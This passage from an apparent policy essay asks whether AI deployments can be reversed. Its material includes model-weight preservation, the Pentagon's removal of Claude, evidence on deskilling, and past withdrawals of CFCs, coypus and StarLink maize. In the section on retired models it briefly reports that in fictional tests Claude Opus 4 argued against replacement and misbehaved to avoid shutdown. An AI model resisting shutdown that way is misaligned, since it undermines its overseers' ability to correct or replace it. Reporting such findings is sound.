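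Close monitoring can conflict with customers' data policies. Anthropic keeps Fable users' prompts and answers for 30 days because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. InfoQ reports that Microsoft removed Fable from its internal tools on 10 June because this rule conflicted with its own policy of keeping no such data.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

Retiring a model rarely means destroying it. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, found that some models leave the consumer app but keep running elsewhere, and that at least one company keeps its old models in storage. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits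 To Model Weight Preservation*, thought this promise went beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories.

Anthropic gave several reasons for promising to store retired models rather than delete them. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The company also thinks models may have interests that matter morally, though it calls this the most speculative of its reasons. Another reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and when the testers left it no acceptable way to object, it misbehaved to avoid shutdown. Anthropic hopes models will have less cause to resist if they expect to be stored, but it offers no measurements to show that the promise has this effect.

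Storing a model's weights is cheap, but serving the model to the public costs more, and Anthropic says the cost and complexity rise roughly in line with the number of models it keeps running. Users therefore lose access to a retired model even though it still exists. The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026 but left available to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers found this model especially compelling, and makes no commitment to keep other models available. Eight Claude models, including Opus 3, reached their retirement dates during 2026.

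Preserving a model's weights lets Anthropic bring the model back if the withdrawal was a mistake or the replacement turns out to be worse. Anthropic can also study a stored model to find out why it did harm, which may help with repair. But preservation doesn't make the release reversible, because it can't undo advice the model gave or return users to the way they worked before it.

Bringing a model back also requires keeping software that can run its file, and the programs that once used the model have to work with whatever interface exists by then. For example, the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, so a program that sends it gets an error until its owner rewrites it or uses an older version of the API. The change is minor, but a decade of such changes could make a stored model much harder to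 restart than its owners expect, much as StocaMine's tunnels closed while the right to reopen them stayed in force.

The commitment also doesn't specify who would look after the weights if Anthropic ceased to exist. The stored files must stay secret for as long as they exist. If somebody stole and published them, the retired model would be in the same position as LLaMA, and Anthropic could still bring it back but could no longer withdraw it.

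## Organisations and skills built around a system

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer within hours, and customers who had used it for three days went back to older models. The US Department of Defense found it much harder to remove Claude from its classified networks, where staff had used it since late 2024. Although the department wanted to stop using Claude and could order its staff and contractors to comply, it needed more than seven months, and at the end it was using other companies' AI models for the same work.

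An organisation comes to depend on a system in two ways. It builds software and routines around the system, and its people lose the ability to work without it or never gain that ability. The Pentagon's experience is mainly evidence of the first, and the evidence for the second comes from hospitals, schools and software projects.

### A promise of six months

Anthropic and the Defence Department disagreed over contract terms. The company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but said there would be a six-month phase-out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. He wrote on X that it would keep serving the department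 for "no more than six months to allow for a seamless transition", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

Hegseth promised a withdrawal in his post, but nobody is known to have made any rollback claim when the department first adopted Claude.

Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth did not explain why a supply-chain risk could stay on classified networks for another six months. The most likely reason is that the department had no replacement. A week before the order, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). It got there through Palantir, a data-analysis company that works closely with the armed forces. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's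 Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only on unclassified systems. xAI won approval for classified work in the week of the order, and OpenAI signed a deal within hours of it. But in March, Anthropic was still the only company with models running on the classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

### What the department had built around Claude

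Claude's main military task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports and find patterns in them faster than an analyst could. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described it as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software, with no power to launch a weapon. It still affected combat. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days.

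Much of this work ran through Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Developers had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Palantir would therefore have to install another model and rebuild parts of its own software.

Exchanging the model is "simple", according to a source close to Palantir quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but the work around it is slow. Developers have to disconnect each integration separately, and security staff have to approve the replacement before it can be used on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

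Users who had worked with Claude for months had also learned which prompts went badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones, so they might trust it too much at first. The most skilled users would have the most to relearn, because they had built the most elaborate workflows.

One defence official told Axios that disentangling Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass" (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026)). Estimates of how long it would take varied widely. The first in the table comes from Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) and the third from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders gave his estimate to reporters for a story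 that Air Force Times carried.

| When | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Late February, before the order | People familiar with the dispute | Three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool back on classified networks |
| 27 February | Hegseth | No more than six months |
| 17 March | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | More than a month just to start moving off the tools in use against Iran |
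| 19 March | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an existing one |

The actual time fell in the middle. Saunders was describing the certification of a whole new system, whereas the department kept Maven and changed the model inside it. The department also already had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Keeping Maven and having those contracts probably saved time, so an organisation without similar advantages may need longer than seven months.

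### From February to October

Fortune (2026) reported that the United States was at war with Iran within days of the order, and that the military kept using Claude there. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. She could still grant exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). These were for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, where the products would be hardest to give up.

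Many staff were in no hurry to comply. One contractor told Air Force Times that the Pentagon's IT people hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". A technologist said some staff were delaying because they were still creating new workflows with Claude, so the department's dependence was growing during the phase-out. The information chief at one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors had to choose between committing to a rival and leaving themselves a quick way back. People who expect a withdrawal to be temporary have good reason not to comply early, and if enough of them wait, the withdrawal stalls.

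The deadline also moved, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), which drew on internal memos. Six months from Hegseth's post ended on 27 August, but Davies's 180 days ran to 2 September. On 2 April she issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. The new memo no longer called Anthropic an "unacceptable supply chain risk". The Air Force did not pass the order on until 21 May, in a memo less than a page long.

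The Air Force Research Laboratory then told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. This was hard because software companies build on each other's products, so a user may not know that an application relies on Claude. The department depended on companies to find these uses and report them through a web form. These reports were better than Facebook's deletion certificates because the contractors had no obvious reason to lie, but they could still miss uses they didn't know about.

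Two lawsuits continued during the removal but did not stop it. On 27 August, the day the original six months ended, a federal judge in California struck down one supply-chain designation but left the department free to change suppliers (Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, four days before the revised deadline, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A group of former officials was still asking that court to reconsider in late October (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*), after the department had stopped using Claude.

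The department was still testing replacements in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

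The Pentagon confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of a BBC report of 5 October, attributes the delay to the number of systems Claude was in. But the BBC's sources contradicted part of Michael's account, saying the military had still been using Claude for intelligence work in these systems until early October, including for operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

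Maven was the main platform for that work, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if Claude had been removed from Maven but not from other tools, or if Maven had a new default model but some old workflows still used Claude. Michael had an interest in presenting the move as nearly finished, and the BBC's sources were anonymous. No public record settles the matter.

The withdrawal Hegseth promised therefore happened, about five weeks late, but it was not seamless. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and that removing them is painful.

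### A new supplier for the same work

By September, people using Maven were using ChatGPT and Grok for work they had previously done with Claude. Michael said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok much faster. He was defending his own policy, and nobody has published a test of the models on the same military tasks, but the work evidently continued.

The department had replaced one company's model with other companies' models, but it still used language models to read intelligence and suggest what matters. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. Having several is good protection against a company that falls behind, raises its prices or refuses the customer's terms. It does not help if the harm comes from giving the work to AI at all. If language models in general led analysts to approve targets too quickly, for example,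 moving from Claude to Grok would not solve the problem.

The same applies outside the military. If Airbnb replaced the Qwen model that summarises its support cases, that would be little evidence of whether it could go back to having people write the summaries.

An organisation that gives up a tool needs people who can do the work without it. The Pentagon's removal of Claude provides only limited evidence of this. In March an official told Air Force Times that staff were searching some large datasets by hand, with programs such as Microsoft Excel, and thought the change wasteful. They could still do the work, perhaps because Claude had been in use for less than a year and a half and most of them had learned the job before it arrived.

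### What happens to skill while a tool is in use

The best-known evidence that experts get worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge doctors by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools analyse the camera image and draw a box around anything suspicious. Four centres in Poland introduced these tools at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI.

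In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI tool in the three months before it arrived with those in the three months after.

| Period | AI in use | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
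| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, adenoma detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

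The two groups may have differed. Patients were randomly assigned to have AI or not once the tools arrived, but they were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the second period against 795 in the first, a rise of 74%, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill.

The last row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. Randomised trials have mostly found that AI raises detection, yet these doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps workload or a change in patients pushed detection down for everyone, or perhaps the doctors' own searching had got bad enough to lower the AI-assisted results as well. The study cannot separate these explanations. It is a warning, but one before-and-after comparison at four centres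 is not enough to show that AI deskills doctors in general.

A school trial gives stronger evidence, because researchers assigned the tool at random. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, one group practised with textbooks and notes, another also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had a version of the chatbot that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers. All three groups then sat an exam with no help.

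During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. When the researchers took the tools away for the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The hint-giving group showed neither this loss nor a significant gain. The students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, so neither they nor a teacher looking at their practice scores would have noticed the problem before the exam.

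Adults show a similar effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, against 67% for those who could not. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code.

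Both experiments measured learning over hours, and their subjects failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. Both effects could make it harder for an organisation to withdraw a tool, since experienced staff may get worse at the work and new staff may never become good at it.

Skills also decay at different rates. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though they seldom practised these skills. They had more trouble tracking their position without the map display and working out what to do when an instrument failed. If office work is similar, analysts who stop reading raw reports would still be able to read them, but might be worse at noticing what is missing.

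### When nobody will work without the tool

Measuring what people would lose if a tool were withdrawn requires comparing people who have it with people who don't. METR, an American research group that tests AI systems, found that this comparison can become hard to make. In 2025 it had published a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

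METR started a larger version in August 2025 and explained in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, why it could no longer rely on the results. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The measured effect had reversed. Returning developers were now about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger.

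Holding tasks back from the experiment distorts its result. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, it saves 25% of the time overall. But if the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, because they don't mind doing those by hand, AI will appear to save nothing. Such an experiment therefore becomes worse at measuring how much people depend on a tool as their dependence grows.

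Most of these developers could presumably still write code by hand, though more slowly and with less pleasure, so their refusal to work without AI does not prove that they have lost the ability. But it is still a problem for a rollback, because a workplace loses its comparison group, as Facebook did, when no team is left that works without AI. Its managers can then no longer easily find out whether the tool still helps, and the first real test of working without it will be the withdrawal itself.

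### How lost skill removes the fallback

When an organisation stops using an AI tool but still has to do the work, it falls back on its own staff. This can fail even if the staff have kept their skills, because the amount of work has grown. Suppose a team could handle 100 reports a day by hand and handles 1,000 with AI. Without the tool, 900 reports a day go unread unless the organisation hires nine more teams or accepts less work. If Montgomery's figure of a thousand potential targets a day is right, the Pentagon is in this position. Its analysts could go back to reading reports themselves, but not fast enough for its current operations.

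Lost skill then reduces what the remaining staff can do. A fall like the one in the Polish hospitals, from 28.4% to 22.4%, would cut the team's output from 100 reports to about 79 of the same quality. Staff might also make errors that nobody notices, which is worse than a backlog because a backlog is visible.

Staff turnover also reduces a team's ability to work without AI, even if nobody forgets anything. If a tenth of a team leaves every year and the replacements have only ever worked with AI, 59% of the team will have done the job without it after five years, and 48% after seven. The people who remember how also tend to become managers, which leaves nobody who does the work by hand every day and could teach the others.

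Losing a skill is often a reasonable trade. Few people mind that clerks can no longer add long columns of figures in their heads, because calculators are cheap, reliable and easy to replace. AI models are riskier to rely on, since a government order or a fault common to several models could make them all unavailable at once. Whether the trade is sensible depends on how likely that is and how much harm a slow return to manual work would do, which could be a great deal in a hospital or a military headquarters.

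In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after finding an increase in manual flying errors, so that pilots could still take over if the automation failed. Pilots can practise on a clear day with little traffic, while the automation is still available. An office that wanted the same protection would have to give some staff real cases to work through without AI every week, and accept that they would be slower. Managers are likely to cut that practice time first, because its benefit is hard to see until the tool fails.

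## Withdrawals that worked

Failed rollbacks attract more attention than successful ones, so a collection of failures cannot show how often reversal fails. People have also withdrawn things that were already widespread. Governments ended almost all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, trappers in Britain caught the entire wild population of coypus, and an American recall removed nearly all of an unapproved maize from human food.

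### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-flammable gases that companies sold from the 1930s as refrigerants, and later for spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that sunlight would break CFCs down high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light.

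Nobody is known to have made a rollback claim when CFCs went on sale, but DuPont made one after scientists warned that they might deplete ozone. The American company, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. It then spent years arguing that the evidence fell short. When three US senators reminded DuPont of the promise in early 1988, it refused to stop. Weeks later a scientific panel reported ozone losses over populated northern countries, and the company announced that it would phase CFCs out. DuPont kept the promise thirteen years after making it, partly because by then it expected to sell the substitutes.

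Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a full phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

Trade rules and money brought in countries that might have stayed out. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so each country that joined left non-members with fewer places to buy or sell them. Arthur's increasing returns thus favoured withdrawal. A Multilateral Fund, paid for by rich countries, has given developing ones more than $4 billion since 1991 to convert their factories and equipment. In November 2026 allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that an expert panel put the fund's needs for 2027–2029 at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, the parties agreed on $695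 million, a little over half the panel's lowest figure, and $335 million of that was unspent money carried over. A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the worldwide cost of the whole withdrawal from 1987 to 2060 at $235 billion, and the benefits at about twice that.

The Secretariat counts 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances as phased out. Governments report their own figures, but scientists can check them by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US oceanic and atmospheric agency, found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. Facebook had no such check on the people who certified that they had deleted its data, because a hidden file gives off nothing that outsiders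 can measure. Ozone monitoring has gaps, though, and in November 2026 the parties could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), used as substitutes, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains. The parties agreed to cut them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, but world production and use peaked only in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The substitutes made the first withdrawal acceptable by keeping refrigerators working, but they also led to a second withdrawal.

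Recovery of existing CFCs has barely started. Some remain in building insulation and landfills, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), and the fund is now paying 127 countries to list their stocks of used or unwanted chemicals and plan their disposal. Nobody can collect the gas already in the air. CFC-12, the most common type, lasts about a century there on average, so even with no new leaks, more than half of the amount in the air in 2010 will remain in 2066.

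According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Companies had been selling CFCs for half a century by 1980, so that benchmark predates the ozone hole but not the technology. Between about 2000 and 2025, the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica fell about a third of the way to where it was before the hole appeared.

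The ozone layer may recover later than projected. Factories are still allowed to make ozone-depleting substances as raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5% escapes. Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the typical loss at 3.6% and calculated that, if it continues, it will delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) had estimated that ending these emissions would return chlorine there to its 1980 level almost four years sooner. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

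The ozone layer's recovery can't be judged from a single season. The 2025 ozone hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records because the ring of winds around Antarctica was unusually strong. NOAA (2026) still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. It quotes the NASA ozone researcher Paul Newman, who estimated that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

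### The coypu

The coypu is a South American rodent that can weigh 8 kilograms. British fur farmers began importing it in 1929, some animals escaped, and by about 1960 perhaps 200,000 were living in the wetlands of eastern England. They ate crops and reeds, and burrowed into the riverbanks that protect low farmland from flooding. There is no known evidence that anyone had promised to recover escaped coypus.

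The first campaign against coypus ran from 1962 to 1965, according to Baker's *Eradicating Muskrat, Coypu and Mink from Great Britain*. The very cold winter of 1962–63 killed most of the animals, and trappers cleared the edges of the range but left a remnant in its centre, the Norfolk Broads. Control then continued at a lower level. Coypus can produce a litter every four to five months, and after a run of mild winters their numbers were rising again by the mid-1970s, according to the magazine Shooting UK. The campaign failed as the earlier arithmetic predicts, because stopping early gave the survivors time to breed.

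In 1977 the government set up a strategy group, which concluded that eradication was possible with more trappers and a clearer plan. Biologists could estimate how many trappers it would take because they had modelled births, losses to trapping and deaths in winters of different severity. Once trapping began, they could check the model using the age of each animal caught, which staff found by dissecting the carcass. A coypu killed in 1984 at the age of three must have been alive in 1981, when the trappers missed it. By adding up such cases, the biologists could work out how many animals there had been in each past year, and so what share the trappers had caught. They could not have worked this out from the number caught alone, because it can fall either when there are fewer animals or when trappers search less hard.

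The second campaign began in 1981 with 24 trappers and a fixed ten-year limit. Spring traps and poison were illegal against coypus, so the trappers caught the animals in cages, some of them set on baited rafts (Conservation Evidence's *Cage trapping coypus (Myocastor coypus) on baited rafts*).

Trappers would lose their jobs once they had caught the last coypu, so the government offered them a bonus for finishing early. Simon Baker, a biologist who had studied the raft traps, described it in slides from a talk (Baker (2013)). Trappers would receive up to three years' pay if they finished within six years, and the bonus would then shrink until the campaign ended in 1991. If it shrank evenly to nothing, each year of delay after the sixth cost a trapper three quarters of a year's pay, so he effectively earned only a quarter of his salary for each extra year. A bounty for each animal would instead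 have given trappers a reason to leave some to breed.

The number of adult coypus fell from about 6,000 in 1981 to almost none by the spring of 1987, just inside the six years. The trappers had killed around 35,000 animals, nearly six times the starting number of adults, because the survivors kept breeding. They were also lucky to have more cold winters than usual. The campaign cost about £2.5 million, and the agriculture ministry declared it a success in January 1989. Staff believed that a few coypus probably remained after the trapping stopped, and used bait and camera rafts to look for signs of them. No population has re-established itself.

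France has trapped coypus without a plan to eradicate them. Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *Aquatic invasive alien rodents in Western France*, found that about 3,000 trappers in the west of the country removed some 288,000 rodents in 2016, about 80% of them coypus. That is more than six times as many coypus in one year as the British trappers killed in their whole campaign, yet Bonnet and colleagues concluded that the trapping was not limiting the population. The British faced a smaller coypu population, confined to one region, and had no neighbouring country from which coypus could walk in. Panzacchi, Cocchi and colleagues (2007), in *Population control of coypu Myocastor coypus in Italy compared to eradication in UK*, weighed control against eradication for Italy, where control has no end date.

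### StarLink maize

StarLink was maize genetically engineered to make Cry9C, a protein that kills caterpillars. In tests the protein broke down slowly in stomach-like conditions, as some food allergens do, so in 1998 the EPA approved StarLink only for animal feed and industrial uses such as ethanol. Growers had to plant a 660-foot buffer around their fields and keep the harvest out of food. Aventis, the European company that owned StarLink by 1999, was responsible for making sure they complied.

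The written condition on StarLink maize required containment, and nobody is known to have promised a recall. Containment failed within three seasons. Farmers delivered StarLink to the same grain stores as ordinary maize, and some said nobody had told them of the restriction. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups reported finding StarLink DNA in taco shells. Kraft, which sold the shells, recalled them within days, and food companies went on to recall nearly 300 products.

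Aventis stopped selling StarLink seed and agreed to pay for the government to buy the 2000 harvest at 25 cents a bushel above the market price. In October it asked the EPA to cancel the licence. Farmers had planted StarLink on only about 0.4% of the country's maize land, but the grain had already mixed with other maize. By the following spring, Aventis estimated that about 430 million bushels in storage contained StarLink, roughly nine times what the StarLink fields had produced. StarLink had also got into other companies' seed, and the government spent up to $20 million buying back that seed.

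Unlike the bentgrass that escaped from the Oregon trials, StarLink maize stopped spreading when the seed was gone, because farmers buy fresh hybrid seed each year and the plant hardly survives without people. The recovered grain could legally be used for feed or fuel, and animals ate most of it.

Over the first winter, federal inspectors found StarLink in roughly a tenth of the grain samples they tested. Positive results became rare over the next few years, though traces still turned up, as in 2005, when campaigners reported StarLink in food aid sent to Central America. In 2008, after a recall of about seven years, EPA concluded that the protein had nearly disappeared from human food, and the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its advice to test for it.

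Estimates of the cost to Aventis range from about $100 million to $1 billion, depending on what they include. It paid $110 million in one settlement with farmers who had grown ordinary maize. In 2007 the economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated that the contamination lowered American maize prices by 6.8% for at least a year. On a crop of about 10 billion bushels selling for a little under $2 each, that would have cost farmers more than $1 billion and saved buyers the same amount.

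The repair probably wasn't needed to protect people's health. Of 51 people who reported reactions, 28 had symptoms that could have been allergic, and government scientists found no antibodies to Cry9C in the blood they tested. Advisers to EPA warned that the test might have missed some cases. EPA reconsidered its feed-only condition, announcing in 2001 that it would no longer approve an engineered crop for feed but not for food.

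### What the successes shared

The Montreal Protocol achieved withdrawal, but most of the ozone layer's repair is still to come. The British campaign achieved recovery, and StarLink's recall came close. Despite these differences, the three cases had several conditions in common.

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Coypu | StarLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | A few dozen producers, but hundreds of millions of users | None after the fur farms closed | One seed owner, and growers it could trace |
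| Reproduction | None | Fast, but trapping was faster | Only if people planted the seed |
| Substitute | HCFCs, HFCs and other gases | Not needed | Ordinary maize |
| Money | Fund of more than $4 billion, plus industry's own spending | About £2.5 million | The company responsible could pay |
| Authority able to finish | A treaty that every country joined | One ministry, with a mandate to the last animal | EPA and USDA, for the American supply |

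The treaty and the StarLink recall could each work through a narrow point of control. The treaty dealt with producers rather than every refrigerator owner, and the recall could cut off the supply of StarLink seed. There was no such point for the coypu, so trappers had to catch the animals one by one, which was easier because they lived in a single region. There was none for LLaMA either once its weights had leaked. Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 because only the company and its cloud partners were running the model.

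The crews removing Scotts's bentgrass, like the coypu trappers, were looking for targets that were few and hard to find, but the company's duty to pay for the work ended before they finished. The coypu campaign kept its funding and mandate until the end. Farmers who relied on dicamba had no good substitute against resistant weeds, and the authority that could have let the licence lapse kept renewing it. Chlordecone in the soil, like CFCs in the air, cannot be collected, but CFCs are probably clearing from the atmosphere faster than chlordecone is from the worst-contaminated soils.

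Removal largely failed at StocaMine even though the site had one holder, waste that could not multiply, and a state with the power to order removal. Funding was short, but the state could have provided it, as it eventually did for a small part of the waste. These conditions therefore make success possible but do not guarantee it. The successful efforts also penalized delay. Coypu trappers lost pay for each year they ran late, and countries outside the Protocol lost trade. Officials at StocaMine faced no penalty for commissioning another study, while the tunnels went on closing.

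These three cases were picked because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often withdrawals succeed. They also cannot prove that the five conditions caused the success, because nobody has searched for failed withdrawals that met all five.

### How often eradication succeeds

Ecologists have come closest to measuring a success rate, because they keep records of campaigns against invasive species. Therese Pluess and colleagues (2012) found that 51% of 173 campaigns against invasive insects, plants and plant diseases had succeeded. In a related paper the same year, they found that local campaigns did better than regional or national ones. Dena Spatz and colleagues (2022) found that 88% of 1,550 attempts to remove invasive mammals and other vertebrates from 998 islands had succeeded. Islands are easier to clear because they are small and the sea keeps new animals from arriving.

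Smaller areas are easier to clear on the mainland too. Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn studied weed eradication by California's agriculture department and reported in 2002 that professionals could usually clear an infestation smaller than one hectare. The department had eradicated about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares, and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000.

These rates probably overstate how often an escaped organism can be removed. Managers tend to attempt eradication where they expect it to succeed, and failed campaigns are less likely to be published. The cane toad, for example, isn't counted as a failed eradication because nobody has seriously tried to remove every toad from Australia. If managers attempted to eradicate one invasion in three and succeeded in half of those attempts, they would have reversed only one invasion in six.

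No comparable count is known for chemicals, software features or AI models. Compiling one would mean listing every attempted withdrawal, including those that went so smoothly that hardly anyone wrote about them.

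## Does the record apply to AI?

Without a count of attempted withdrawals, an argument from the historical record to AI can't rest on a failure rate. It has to rest on causes, and it has four premises:

1. Rollback promises have failed through identifiable mechanisms.
2. Those mechanisms act on AI deployments.
3. Developers' promises usually cover withdrawal alone.
4. People who believe a technology is reversible deploy it earlier and test it less.

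A claim that an AI system can be rolled back should therefore count in the system's favour only as far as somebody has shown it to be true. Where a mechanism of failure is present and the developer has promised only a partial rollback, people can easily believe that more can be undone than really can. If that belief leads them to test less, a false claim does more harm than no claim. This doesn't mean that developers should hold AI systems back, or that every rollback claim about them is false.

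### 1. Rollback promises have failed through identifiable mechanisms

One objection is that people remember failures and forget successes, so the record makes reversal look harder than it is. The objection is right about how often reversal succeeds. Most campaigns to clear invasive vertebrates from islands succeeded, and medicine has a working system for withdrawing treatments.

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, on condition that they run a confirmatory trial. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) traced all 166 cancer uses that the FDA approved this way up to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were undecided. Conditional licences can therefore end, although someone who knew only the history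 of dicamba might doubt it. We can't calculate a success rate from these figures, because nobody knows how many of the other uses the FDA should have withdrawn.

Applying the record to AI requires causes of failure that people can look for in advance, not a success rate. A fair objection is that anyone can compile a list of mechanisms from past failures and then fit one to any new failure. The best answer is that some people named the mechanism before the promise failed. INERIS listed the conditions for retrieving StocaMine's waste in 1996, before the first drum went underground, and Carol Mallory-Smith warned that planting fields of engineered bentgrass amounted to releasing it. The successes also fit, since StarLink maize could not persist without farmers to plant it and the coypu trappers removed animals faster than they bred. This evidence justifies checking an AI system for the same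 mechanisms, but it can't predict how often rollback will fail.

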